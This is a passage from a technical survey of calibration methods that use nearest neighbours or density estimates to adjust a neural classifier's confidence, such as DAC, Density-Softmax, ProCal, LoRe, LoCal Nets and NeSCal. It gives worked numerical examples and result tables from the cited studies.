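Counting many neighbours reduces the effect of wrong labels. If 5% of all labels are wrong at random, about 15 of the 300 neighbours in the four-layer example are mislabelled. The held-out images have similar numbers of mislabelled neighbours, so the p-values change little. If the wrong labels were concentrated in one region, inputs there would have more mislabelled neighbours than most held-out images do, and their p-values could change more.

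Neighbours can also help find wrong labels. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images whose given label contradicted a highly credible prediction. The examples they show from MNIST and SVHN have wrong or ambiguous labels. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst suggest tracing a model's wrong predictions back to the training examples behind them, which could expose labels that an attacker has altered.

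Even typical examples of a rare class can have low credibility. If the class has only 20 training images, at least 55 of an example's 75 neighbours at each layer must have another label, so its credibility will be low unless the held-out images include many similar cases.

Hashimoto and colleagues found this effect when they tested models on finding names in text. The task has 37 labels, and most words are labelled "not part of a name", so the neighbours of a correctly identified name often have other labels. Adding the label term made kNN-UE 6% to 14% worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, although it improved the method's ECE.

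The trust score avoids this crowding-out by searching each class separately. But the nearest example of a rare class is usually farther away, so correct predictions of that class still tend to get lower scores.

### Neighbours that repeat the network's mistake

Labels provide less independent evidence when the neighbours are found using the network's final layers. Training pulls together the representations of inputs that the network assigns to the same class. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, the image's representation probably lies among those of real 1s, whose labels will seem to confirm the mistake.

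Kotelevskii and colleagues found that the neighbours' vote agreed with the network on 97.5% of CIFAR-100 test images. They present this as a sign that NUQ's uncertainty also applies to the network's predictions. But if a network is right 80% of the time, a vote that agrees with it this often repeats at least seven in eight of its mistakes. The vote can still be useful if its margin is narrower for wrong predictions than for correct ones. The disagreements were mostly on images with high aleatoric uncertainty.

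Searching the earlier layers for neighbours makes the evidence more independent. Papernot and McDaniel tested this with adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Under one attack on MNIST, the network classified only 0.7% of the altered images correctly, while the neighbours' labels gave the correct class for 94.4%. In the early layers, most neighbours of these images still belonged to the original class. Under another attack, the neighbours' labels gave the correct class for only 16.8%.

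An attacker who knows about the method can also target the early layers. Papernot and McDaniel altered images so that their first-layer representations resembled those of another class. This changed the method's prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images and 70% of SVHN images, although many of the altered images looked ambiguous to people.

MACEst reduces the problem by searching a set of examples that the network was not trained on. If the network often mistakes a certain style of 7 for a 1, those mistakes will show up in this set. However, the extra set requires more labelled data. Green and colleagues estimate that training both the classifier and MACEst well takes at least several thousand labelled examples.

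## Rescaling by an amount that depends on density

Temperature scaling divides the logits of every input by the same number. Several methods instead use a number that grows as the input gets farther from the training data. The two best known, density-aware calibration and Density-Softmax, do not use the labels of nearby examples, which Hashimoto and colleagues consider a limitation.

### Density-aware calibration

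Tomani and colleagues developed density-aware calibration (DAC), which measures the distance from an input x to its k-th nearest training example at several layers of the network. It combines these distances, s₁ to s_L, into one number:

S(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L

DAC then divides all the logits by S(x) before the softmax, so S(x) acts as a temperature for that one input.

Suppose DAC uses two layers, with w₀ = 0.2, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. An input at distances 0.3 and 0.2 has S = 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1, and an input at distances 0.9 and 1.0 has S = 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 3. If both have logits of 4, 1 and 0, dividing by S leaves the nearer input's confidence at 0.94. It shrinks the farther input's logits to 1.33, 0.33 and 0, which lowers its confidence to 0.61.

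Like temperature scaling, DAC keeps the order of the logits, so it never changes the predicted class. The weights on the distances must not be negative, because a negative weight would raise confidence on inputs far from the training data. Without this constraint, random variation in a small calibration set could produce such a weight.

Developers fit the weights on held-out familiar inputs by minimising the squared difference between the probabilities and the true labels. They can then pass the rescaled logits to an ordinary calibrator, such as temperature scaling or isotonic regression. If DAC uses no layers, only w₀ remains, and the method reduces to temperature scaling.

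DAC adds a modest amount of computation. Fitting it on ImageNet for a DenseNet-169, a convolutional network, took about 14 minutes. Processing an image took 37 milliseconds, compared with 34 for the fastest ordinary calibrator.

DAC does not fully stop confidence from rising with distance. It normalises the representations to length 1 before comparing them, so they can be at most 2 apart, and S in the example cannot exceed 0.2 + 4 + 2 = 6.2. The logits of a ReLU network have no such limit, so confidence still approaches 1 for inputs far enough away.

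### Corrupted images and unknown objects

Tomani and colleagues tested DAC on 12 networks, each combined with five ordinary calibrators. They averaged ECE over clean images and 18 types of corruption at five severity levels. Adding DAC reduced this average in 59 of the 60 combinations, though by widely varying amounts. The table compares the best result of any ordinary calibrator with the best result of any combination that included DAC.

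| Network and data set | No calibration | Best ordinary calibrator | Best with DAC | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.193 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 11% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.344 | 0.108 | 0.065 | 40% |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 0.133 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 39% |
| Xception, ImageNet | 0.305 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 5% |
| BiT-M, ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 43% |
| ResNeXt-WSL, ImageNet | 0.154 | 0.062 | 0.039 | 37% |
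| ViT-B, ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.033 | 10% |

BiT-M, ResNeXt-WSL and ViT-B are larger networks pretrained on additional images. The paper reports a 12% improvement for ViT-B, but that figure appears to be relative to the uncalibrated network.

DAC's benefit is less clear on the other scores. Adding it to temperature scaling lowered BiT-M's Brier score only from 0.617 to 0.607. On five of the six ImageNet networks, a version of isotonic regression without DAC had the lowest NLL.

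The researchers also tested whether confidence separated ImageNet images from photographs of 200 unfamiliar classes of objects from the ObjectNet collection. For DenseNet-169 with temperature scaling, DAC raised the AUROC only from 0.849 to 0.855, although it had greatly improved the same network's calibration on corrupted images. The AUROC rose more for BiT-M, from 0.785 to 0.828, and hardly at all for Xception, from 0.778 to 0.779.

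These results suggest that DAC is better at correcting the general level of confidence than at identifying unfamiliar inputs. Heavy blur can move nearly every image away from the training data. If the network is overconfident on all of them, lowering every confidence reduces ECE, even if DAC does not separate wrong predictions from correct ones. The AUROC rises only if DAC moves unfamiliar images below familiar ones in the ranking, which is difficult when a sharp photograph of an unknown object lies close to the training data.

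### Weights fitted only on familiar data

DAC learns its weights from familiar inputs and then applies them to inputs that may be much farther from the training data. Suppose S lies between 0.8 and 1.2 for every input in the calibration set. A straight line and a gentle curve might fit these inputs equally well but give temperatures of 2 and 3 for the same heavily corrupted image, and we couldn't tell from the calibration set which is right.

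There is some reason to expect the general direction to carry over. Familiar data include unusual images, on which networks tend to make more mistakes, and the constraint on the weights prevents greater distance from raising the confidence for given logits. But neither fact determines how much the confidence should fall.

When Tomani and colleagues enlarged the calibration set, ECE improved on clean images but got worse under the heaviest corruption. They attribute this to overfitting to familiar data. The result suggests that the weights did not capture a general relationship between distance and accuracy, because if they had, more data should have helped in both cases.

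*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. It argues that a separate correction for each node, fitted on the original data, does not protect against a shift that affects all nodes equally. Such a correction can help when the shift differs between nodes, but only if a signal reveals the difference.

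DAC has an advantage here because its distances can grow even when a shift affects every input equally. The argument still applies if the distances don't change, as they might not for the satellite-image encoders whose representations changed little under simulated cloud.

Independent tests on natural shifts gave mixed results. Roschewitz and colleagues found that DAC substantially improved calibration on mammograms from different scanners. On tissue slides with different staining, it made calibration worse with two of the calibrators. It had little effect on chest X-rays and on two sets of everyday photographs. The consistent gains on synthetic corruption are therefore weak evidence that DAC will help with a particular shift in real use.

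An input-dependent temperature can also be computed from the energy of the logits, −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), instead of from distances. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) introduces this method as energy-based scaling. The energy retains information about the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. The paper reports results comparable to those of methods that use DAC, and sometimes better. However, energy-based scaling is fitted with some unrelated images as well as familiar ones, so the comparison does not show that energy is a better signal than distance. The method also still gives the same confidence to two inputs with identical logits.

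### Multiplying the logits by a density

Bui and Liu (2023), in *Density-Softmax*, multiply the logits by a density p, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

probability of class k = exp(p × zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(p × zⱼ)

This amounts to a temperature of 1/p, so a density of 1/3 has the same effect as S = 3 in DAC. As the density approaches 0, the probabilities approach an even split.

Density-Softmax needs three training steps. Developers first train the network with an extra penalty for large changes in the representation caused by small changes in the input. They then fit a normalising flow to the representations of the training data. Finally, they retrain the last layer with its logits multiplied by the flow's density estimate.

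The paper divides each density by the highest density of any training example. This scaling matters because densities vary enormously in high dimensions. The log-density of a standard Gaussian in 640 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 18, so two ordinary examples can easily differ in density by a factor of tens of millions. Dividing by the maximum would then give nearly all familiar inputs a multiplier close to 0. Bui and Liu's plots show high values for familiar images, so their implementation probably compresses the range more than the formula does.

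They compared Density-Softmax with an ordinary network and with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The table gives the ECEs.

| Test data | Ordinary network | Ensemble | Density-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted) | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.060 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.086 | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-100-C (corrupted) | 0.239 | 0.138 | 0.089 |
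| ImageNet | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 0.103 | 0.047 | 0.042 |

Density-Softmax had the lowest ECE on all three corrupted sets, and on ImageNet it took almost exactly as long per image as the ordinary network. The ensemble took more than twice as long and needed four times as many parameters.

Some of the improvement comes from the penalty rather than the density. Without the penalty, the ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 0.086 instead of 0.060. A much stronger penalty reduced the ECE to 0.039, but accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 95.0%.

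The ordinary network is also a weak baseline because Bui and Liu did not apply temperature scaling to it. In Tomani and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling alone reduced a ResNet-18's average ECE from 0.193 to 0.050. The two papers use different networks and averages, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a general reduction in confidence could explain much of Density-Softmax's advantage over the ordinary network.

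Bui and Liu offer a proof that their method reduces ECE whenever the original network is overconfident in every confidence bin. They show that multiplying by the density never raises confidence, but they overlook that it can lower confidence too far. If accuracy is 0.80 and confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.50, the gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.30.

They also prove that splitting the probability evenly among the K classes is the safest answer far from the data. An uneven split gives some class a probability below 1/K, which risks a larger loss if any class could be the true one. For an input of no known class, however, the even split still gives a confidence of 1/K instead of 0.

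Bui and Liu warn that the method depends on the quality of the density model. If the flow assigns a high density to an unfamiliar input, the multiplier barely changes the confidence of the prediction.

### Density and the confidence of object detectors

Self-driving cars use detectors that locate objects in camera images or laser scans and draw a three-dimensional box around each one. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) adapted three ordinary calibrators to such detectors. Their detectors represent each possible object as a vector of 256 numbers. For each class, the method fits a normalising flow to the vectors of correctly detected training objects, then combines the flows into one density.

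It then limits the log-density to a fixed range and expresses it as d, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the calibration set. The density-aware version of temperature scaling uses d to adjust the temperature T:

temperature for this object = T × (1 + γ tanh(s × d))

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the temperature stays between T(1 − γ) and T(1 + γ). With T = 2, γ = 0.5 and s = −1, an object two standard deviations below the average density gets a temperature of 2.96. The temperature cannot exceed 3, however unfamiliar the object is. Beemelmanns and colleagues added this limit so that extreme densities would not cause excessive corrections.

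The density-aware version of Platt scaling applies the same kind of factor to the logit and to the offset b:

adjusted logit = logit × (1 + γ tanh(s₁ × d)) + b × (1 + γ tanh(s₂ × d))

For isotonic regression, adjusting the steps directly made the fit unstable. The method instead combines confidence and density into one score,

u = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × d + c

and fits the steps to u. Two objects with the same original confidence can therefore get different adjusted confidences.

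Temperature scaling suits these detectors poorly because they convert each logit into a confidence separately, as in Platt scaling. A higher temperature moves each confidence towards 0.5, which raises any confidence that starts below 0.5. For example, raising the temperature from 2 to 3 increases the confidence for a logit of −2 from 0.27 to 0.34. An unfamiliar object with a low score would then get a higher confidence of being real. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can lower a confidence whether it starts above or below 0.5.

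The table shows results for a camera-based detector with a separate calibrator for each class. The error is a version of ECE that compares confidence with the share of detections that match a real object. In the last column, the training and calibration data came from Boston and the test data from Singapore.

| Calibrator | Familiar data | Corrupted data | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
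| Temperature scaling | 0.053 | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| Temperature scaling with density | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Platt scaling | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| Platt scaling with density | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.051 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.036 |

Density helped every calibrator under both kinds of shift, but its contribution was small on corrupted data. Fitting a separate isotonic regression for each class, instead of one for all classes, reduced the error on that data from 0.120 to 0.074, and adding density reduced it only to 0.072. This gain almost disappeared when Beemelmanns and colleagues replaced the flow with a mixture of Gaussians, a simpler density model. Density helped most under the change of city, where it reduced the error of isotonic regression by 29%.

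### An extra option to abstain

All of these methods still have to divide their confidence among the known classes or, in the detector's case, give each known class a score. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz add an option to abstain in their method, unified uncertainty calibration. It starts with the temperature-scaled logits and an epistemic score u(x), such as the average distance to the input's nearest neighbours. A fitted function τ converts the score into an extra logit, and the softmax covers the classes and the extra option together:

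probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / (Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) + exp(τ(u(x))))

Suppose the class logits are 4, 1 and 0. If the abstain logit is 2, the top class has a probability of 0.83 and abstaining has 0.11. If the input is farther from the training data and the abstain logit is 5, the top class falls to 0.26 and abstaining rises to 0.72, so the method abstains. Unlike a higher temperature, a high enough abstain logit can push the probability of every known class towards 0.

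Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz fit τ without examples of unfamiliar inputs, although these would be ideal. They take the 5% of familiar calibration images with the highest epistemic scores, relabel them "abstain", and choose τ to minimise the NLL. The probability of abstaining therefore reflects how much an input resembles the most unusual familiar images, not how likely it is to belong to an unknown class.

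They compared the unified method with the usual practice of abstaining whenever the epistemic score exceeds a threshold, regardless of the class logits. The threshold method abstains with a confidence of 1, so its NLL becomes infinite if it wrongly rejects even one familiar image. The unified method can assign an intermediate probability to abstaining. It can also accept an unusual image whose class is clear, or reject a slightly unusual image whose class is ambiguous. However, it may wrongly accept a foreign image if the network gives it a very high logit.

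The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 with neighbour distance as the epistemic score. Abstaining counts as an error for familiar classes and is the only correct answer for unknown classes.

| Test images | Error, threshold | Error, unified | ECE, threshold | ECE, unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 27.4% | 27.1% | 0.073 | 0.065 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted) | 72.7% | 73.7% | 0.550 | 0.566 |
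| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 81.4% | 82.1% | 0.545 | 0.574 |
| NINCO (unknown, similar classes) | 73.3% | 68.2% | 0.351 | 0.310 |
| iNaturalist (unknown classes) | 58.5% | 51.1% | 0.196 | 0.146 |
| Textures (unknown classes) | 10.5% | 9.3% | 0.060 | 0.048 |

The unified method did better on unknown classes and slightly worse on changed images of known classes. Both methods were very poorly calibrated on those changed images, probably because they often abstained with high confidence on images the network could have classified correctly. For comparison, the ordinary ResNet-50 in Bui and Liu's tests, which could not abstain, had an ECE of 0.103 on ImageNet-C.

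The choice of epistemic score often mattered more than how the score was combined with the logits. With the Mahalanobis distance, the threshold method's error on iNaturalist was 16.5%, compared with 58.5% for neighbour distance. But its error on ordinary ImageNet images rose from 27.4% to 34.1%.

The shape of τ also affected the error. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tried a linear function, fitted on the same familiar images. With neighbour distance, it reduced the error on iNaturalist from the non-linear function's 51.1% to 34.9%, but raised the error on textures from 9.3% to 26.7%. The relabelled calibration images contain no unknown classes, so they cannot be used to predict which shape will work better on a particular kind of unfamiliar input.

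## Calibrating within each neighbourhood

Local calibration methods compare a classifier's confidence with its accuracy on similar labelled examples, so they can raise or lower the confidence. Density-aware calibration (DAC) and similar methods instead assume that confidence should fall as an input gets farther from the training data. But a classifier can be underconfident in a sparse region. If it is right 90% of the time there and gives a confidence of 0.80, lowering the confidence increases the calibration error.

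### Adding proximity to confidence

Xiong and colleagues designed ProCal to correct proximity bias, the difference in accuracy between sparse and dense regions at the same confidence. Both versions of ProCal estimate the probability that a prediction is correct from the classifier's confidence c and the input's proximity d.

The first version, density-ratio calibration, applies Bayes' rule. It divides the calibration set into correct and wrong predictions, and uses kernel density estimation to find how densely each group is packed around the point (c, d):

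P(correct | c, d) = p(c, d | correct) / (p(c, d | correct) + r × p(c, d | wrong))

where r is the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of correct ones. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, so r is 0.25. In a sparse region, at a confidence of 0.9, the density is 1 for correct predictions and 2 for wrong ones. The adjusted confidence is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. In a dense region, at the same original confidence, the densities are 4 and 1, and the adjusted confidence is 4 / (4 + 0.25) = 0.94. The method needs only two-dimensional densities, which take far less data to estimate than a density over the whole representation.

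The second version, bin-mean-shift, sorts the calibration set into cells by confidence and proximity, and moves every confidence in a cell by the same amount:

adjusted confidence = c + λ × (accuracy in the cell − mean confidence in the cell)

Suppose a cell has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70. With a shrinkage λ of 0.5, the shift is 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.90) = −0.10, so a confidence of 0.92 becomes 0.82. With λ = 1, it would become 0.72.

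Xiong and colleagues use 0.5 throughout because small cells give unreliable estimates. In a cell of 25 examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.09, so a full shift could easily overcorrect. However, a half shift leaves half of any real gap uncorrected.

They prove that, in two-class problems with unlimited data and λ = 1, bin-mean-shift never raises the Brier score. The score falls by the average squared gap between accuracy and confidence, which is 0.04 for the cell above. The same algebra gives a reduction of 0.03 for λ = 0.5. The proof does not cover small cells, where noise in the measured accuracy can outweigh the benefit.

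### Where ProCal helped and where it did not

The table shows results with and without ProCal. PIECE is the version of ECE that also groups predictions by proximity. Xiong and colleagues applied bin-mean-shift after isotonic regression and after histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. They applied density-ratio calibration in the other cases.

| Test data | First calibrator | ECE without ProCal | ECE with ProCal | PIECE without ProCal | PIECE with ProCal |
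|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (many rare species) | None | 0.0485 | 0.0078 | 0.0491 | 0.0151 |
| iNaturalist | Temperature scaling | 0.0203 | 0.0070 | 0.0234 | 0.0143 |
| iNaturalist | Multiclass isotonic regression | 0.0105 | 0.0098 | 0.0163 | 0.0164 |
| Yahoo questions by topic | Isotonic regression | 0.0064 | 0.0084 | 0.0208 | 0.0175 |
| Sentence pairs from new sources | Isotonic regression | 0.0088 | 0.0143 | 0.0246 | 0.0261 |
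| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | Histogram binning | 0.0469 | 0.0688 | 0.0732 | 0.0776 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | Temperature scaling | 0.0760 | 0.0238 | 0.0795 | 0.0327 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Multiclass isotonic regression | 0.0028 | 0.0122 | 0.0424 | 0.0273 |

On iNaturalist, ProCal reduced the ECE of the raw confidences from 4.85% to 0.78%, but not all of this reduction came from using proximity. Density-ratio calibration also rescales confidence flexibly, and multiclass isotonic regression, which ignores proximity, reached 1.05% by itself. Isotonic regression's PIECE of 0.0163 was also close to the 0.0143 that ProCal reached after temperature scaling. With 50,000 test images, or about 333 per cell, even a perfectly calibrated classifier could get a PIECE of this size by chance.

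Adding bin-mean-shift to a binning method often raised ECE. Isotonic regression had probably already removed most of the error that depends on confidence, so a second correction based on small cells added more error through noise than it removed. The last row, for drawings, has a different explanation. Isotonic regression had a very low ECE there but a PIECE 15 times as high, which suggests that errors in sparse and dense regions cancelled out. ProCal reduced those errors, and ECE rose because they no longer cancelled as fully.

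ProCal adds little running time. With a Vision Transformer, the time per image rose from 5.60 milliseconds to 5.70 with bin-mean-shift and 6.29 with density-ratio calibration. Performance was best with 10 to 50 neighbours and declined with more, as the neighbourhoods became less local.

### Using the examples around the input

At a given confidence, ProCal applies the same correction in two equally sparse regions, even if the classifier is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other. LoRe, the recalibration method that Luo and colleagues proposed with their local calibration error (LCE), avoids this by using the examples around each input. Horowitz and Gal describe it as estimating correctness from local accuracy, with closer examples getting more weight:

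adjusted confidence = Σ weightᵢ × correctᵢ / Σ weightᵢ

This is the weighted accuracy that LCE compares with confidence. In the earlier LCE example, where that accuracy was 0.5, LoRe would lower the confidence from 0.8 to 0.5.

LoRe adjusts only the confidence in the predicted class. KCal, by Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), estimates a probability for every class from the density of that class's examples around the input. If the examples' total weights are 1.2 for "1", 0.6 for "7" and 0.2 for "9", the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Barbera and colleagues point out that LoRe measures distance in the network's existing representation, while KCal learns a new one in which these estimates work better. Because KCal's estimates replace the classifier's own probabilities, they can change the predicted class.

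### LoCal Nets

Barbera and colleagues use similar estimates to train a small network, which then no longer needs the stored examples. Their method, LoCal Nets, takes the original network's representation and produces a new representation with fewer dimensions, along with new logits. During training, it calculates the weighted class frequencies q around each example in the new representation and minimises

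average of [JS distance between p and q + λ × −log(q for the true class)]

where p is the list of probabilities from the new logits. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance compares two lists of probabilities by measuring how far each is from their average. For the digit network's probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 and local frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 0.10. Identical lists have a distance of 0, and lists with no class in common have a distance of 0.83.

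The first term makes predictions match the labels nearby. The second makes the neighbourhoods more informative by moving examples with the same label closer together. If λ or the kernel's bandwidth is too large, whole classes can collapse into single clusters, so developers have to tune both.

Barbera and colleagues compared the method with others on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TissueMNIST, a set of medical images. The table shows the NLLs.

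| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.494 | 1.502 | 2.100 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.362 | 1.277 | 1.112 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.332 | 1.154 | 1.052 |
| KCal | 0.340 | 1.351 | 1.021 |
| LoCal Nets | 0.347 | 1.125 | 1.012 |

LoCal Nets had the lowest NLL on two of the three data sets. Some of this advantage comes from accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot change. LoCal Nets raised it from 67.0% to 68.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 60.3% to 63.0% on TissueMNIST. On ECE, LoCal Nets did best on CIFAR-100, but Dirichlet calibration, which uses no distances, did best on the other two data sets.

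LoCal Nets also had the lowest average LCE on all three data sets, for example 0.0144 on TissueMNIST compared with 0.0165 for KCal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because LCE is close to what the method minimises.

The method's link to proximity bias is indirect. Local calibration with tolerance ε limits the difference between sparse and dense groups to 2ε, but only if the tolerance holds at every input. LoCal Nets minimises an average, which can be small while some inputs have large errors. Its largest LCE was 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and 0.73 on TissueMNIST. LCE is not exactly ε, and its maximum is very noisy, but with an ε of 0.70 the bound would guarantee almost nothing, because it would allow a difference of 1.4 out of a possible 2.

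### Smoothing predictions during training

ProCal, LoRe, KCal and LoCal Nets all correct a network that has already been trained. NeSCal, which Horowitz and Gal developed, changes the training itself. It adds a penalty when the network gives neighbouring training examples different probabilities:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × average JS divergence between neighbours' probabilities

Cross-entropy is the NLL on the training labels. The JS divergence is the square of the JS distance, which Horowitz and Gal scale to lie between 0 and 1. The penalty uses no labels, so it would be lowest if the network gave every input the same probabilities, but the cross-entropy prevents this.

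NeSCal first trains with cross-entropy alone, until the representation is informative. It then finds each example's 10 nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer and keeps this set of neighbours fixed. The penalty starts at full strength and gradually fades. On CIFAR, the method added less than 1% to training time, and it doesn't slow the finished network.

To find out when smoothing helps, Horowitz and Gal analyse a simpler operation that replaces the confidences of two neighbours, i and j, with their average. Write a for the true probability that a prediction is correct and e for the error, confidence minus a. If both neighbours always have the same predicted class, averaging reduces the expected sum of their squared errors exactly when

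(aᵢ − aⱼ)² < average of (eᵢ − eⱼ)² over repeated training runs

Suppose two inputs have true probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, and the model gives them confidences of 0.95 and 0.65 in every run. The errors are +0.15 and −0.05. The condition holds because the squared difference between the true probabilities, 0.10², is less than the squared difference between the errors, 0.20². Averaging gives both inputs a confidence of 0.80, and the sum of squared errors falls from 0.025 to 0.010.

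### Results of NeSCal

Horowitz and Gal tested NeSCal on eleven combinations of a data set and a network. It had a lower NLL than ordinary cross-entropy training in all eleven, by 3.9% to 11.7% on images but only 0.4% to 1.3% on tables and text. The next table shows the NLLs on images before and after temperature scaling. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Data set and network | Cross-entropy | NeSCal | Cross-entropy, temperature scaled | NeSCal, temperature scaled |
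|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.197 | 0.175 | 0.158 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 | 0.803 | 0.849 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.879 | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.761 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.470 | 1.413 | 1.442 | 1.410 |

NeSCal kept its advantage after temperature scaling, but the gains shrank to between 0.6% and 8.9%. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling alone reduced NLL more than NeSCal alone did.

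Smoothing seems to produce most of the remaining gain by making the predictions more informative, which NLL measures and ECE does not, rather than by improving calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECEs of the two kinds of training differed by at most 0.0032 in these five settings. Accuracy rose in four of them, for example from 75.3% to 77.2% for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. NeSCal's confidences also separated correct from wrong predictions better in all five.

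The gains depended on having the right neighbours. In three control experiments, linking random pairs of examples gave a higher NLL than linking nearest neighbours. On some of the tabular and text datasets, neighbours already had very similar predictions when the penalty began, so there was little to smooth. On Tiny-ImageNet, neighbours' predictions differed a lot, but only about half of the linked pairs had the same predicted class, so smoothing may also have removed real differences.

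NeSCal was not always the best training method. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of online posts sorted by topic, its NLL after temperature scaling was 0.729, compared with 0.636 for label smoothing, which trains the network to give the true label slightly less than full probability. On corrupted images, NeSCal improved NLL and ECE over cross-entropy training in four of the five image settings.

### Errors that neighbours share

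Averaging can't remove an error that all the neighbours share. If the network is overconfident by 0.15 on each of the same two inputs, whose true probabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, it predicts 0.95 and 0.85. Replacing both predictions with their average, 0.90, leaves them 0.15 too high on average. The sum of squared errors rises from 0.045 to 0.050, because averaging also removes the real difference between the inputs.

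Averaging also helps less when neighbours share part of their error. Suppose the errors at two neighbours have zero mean and a standard deviation of 0.10 across training runs. Averaging the two predictions then helps if the true probabilities differ by less than 0.14 when the errors are independent, or by less than 0.045 when their correlation is 0.9. Errors in neighbouring predictions from one network are probably positively correlated, so the limit in practice is likely to be lower than for independent errors.

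Temperature scaling can correct an error shared by every region, which is one reason to combine it with NeSCal. But if the digit network is overconfident by 0.15 on all slanted 7s and underconfident by 0.15 on all round 9s, a single temperature can't correct both errors. Smoothing among the 7s or among the 9s doesn't correct them either.

LoRe, KCal and LoCal Nets can correct such errors because they use labels. If the network's accuracy on held-out slanted 7s is 0.70 where its confidence is 0.85, LoRe lowers the confidence to about 0.70. All three methods need correct labels. If annotators mislabelled the slanted 7s in the calibration set in the same way, the methods would adjust the probabilities to fit the wrong labels.

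### Global and local calibrators compared

Horowitz and Gal also applied five post-hoc calibrators to every network they trained. Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration use only the network's output, while LoRe, LoCal Nets and DAC also use its representation. They trained each network with eight methods, including ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing and NeSCal. For each setting and training method, they report only the calibrator with the best result.

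The five image settings and eight training methods make 40 combinations. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 17 of them, DAC in 10, LoCal Nets in 7, LoRe in 6 and Dirichlet calibration in none. For networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, temperature scaling was best in four of the five settings, and DAC beat it in the fifth by only 0.0003.

Local methods helped more after other kinds of training. With label smoothing, LoRe reduced the WideResNet's ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.0056, compared with 0.0119 for temperature scaling. With NeSCal, LoCal Nets reduced the ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.0111, compared with 0.0163. Training with neighbours and calibrating with them can therefore complement each other.

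These counts do not rank the methods reliably. Horowitz and Gal picked the winners using the test results, so small differences may be due to chance, and they counted ties in favour of temperature scaling. They also ran LoRe with a different kernel from the published one and did not tune LoCal Nets for each setting. The test images were similar to the training images, so the comparison does not cover distribution shift, which DAC is mainly meant to handle.

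The results also differ from those of Barbera and colleagues, whose LoCal Nets had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100, ahead of temperature scaling. Barbera and colleagues fitted their calibrators on about 9,000 images, compared with 5,000 in the other study, and local estimates benefit more from extra data than a single temperature does. The two studies also used different networks.

### Inputs without neighbours

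A local method can measure accuracy only where it has labelled examples. Far from those examples, it still produces a confidence, but no nearby evidence supports it.

In bin-mean-shift, the cells with the lowest proximity have no lower limit on proximity. Suppose the example cell, with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70, contains the most isolated digits. A photograph of a shoe with a confidence of 0.92 falls into the same cell, however far it is from any digit, and its confidence is lowered to 0.82. This correction relies on an accuracy measured on unusual digits, which doesn't apply to shoes.

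LoRe can give even more extreme results. Suppose its weights are exp(−distance²/2), a Gaussian kernel. With two examples at distances 1 and 2, the nearer one has about 4.5 times the weight. At distances 10 and 11, it has about 36,000 times the weight. Both weights are tiny, but the formula divides by their sum, so the nearest example alone determines the result. If the classifier was right on that example, the adjusted confidence is almost 1. KCal's probabilities have the same weakness if it uses such a kernel.

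LoCal Nets and NeSCal do not look up neighbours after training, so their output for a shoe depends on how the trained layers extrapolate. Horowitz and Gal prove a bound for linked training examples. The calibration error at one example is at most the error at its neighbour, plus the difference between their true probabilities of being correct, plus √(1.39 × JS divergence). For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the average divergence between neighbours was 0.188 when the penalty began, which makes the last term 0.51. The bound is therefore loose even among training examples, and it does not apply to a new input, which has no links.

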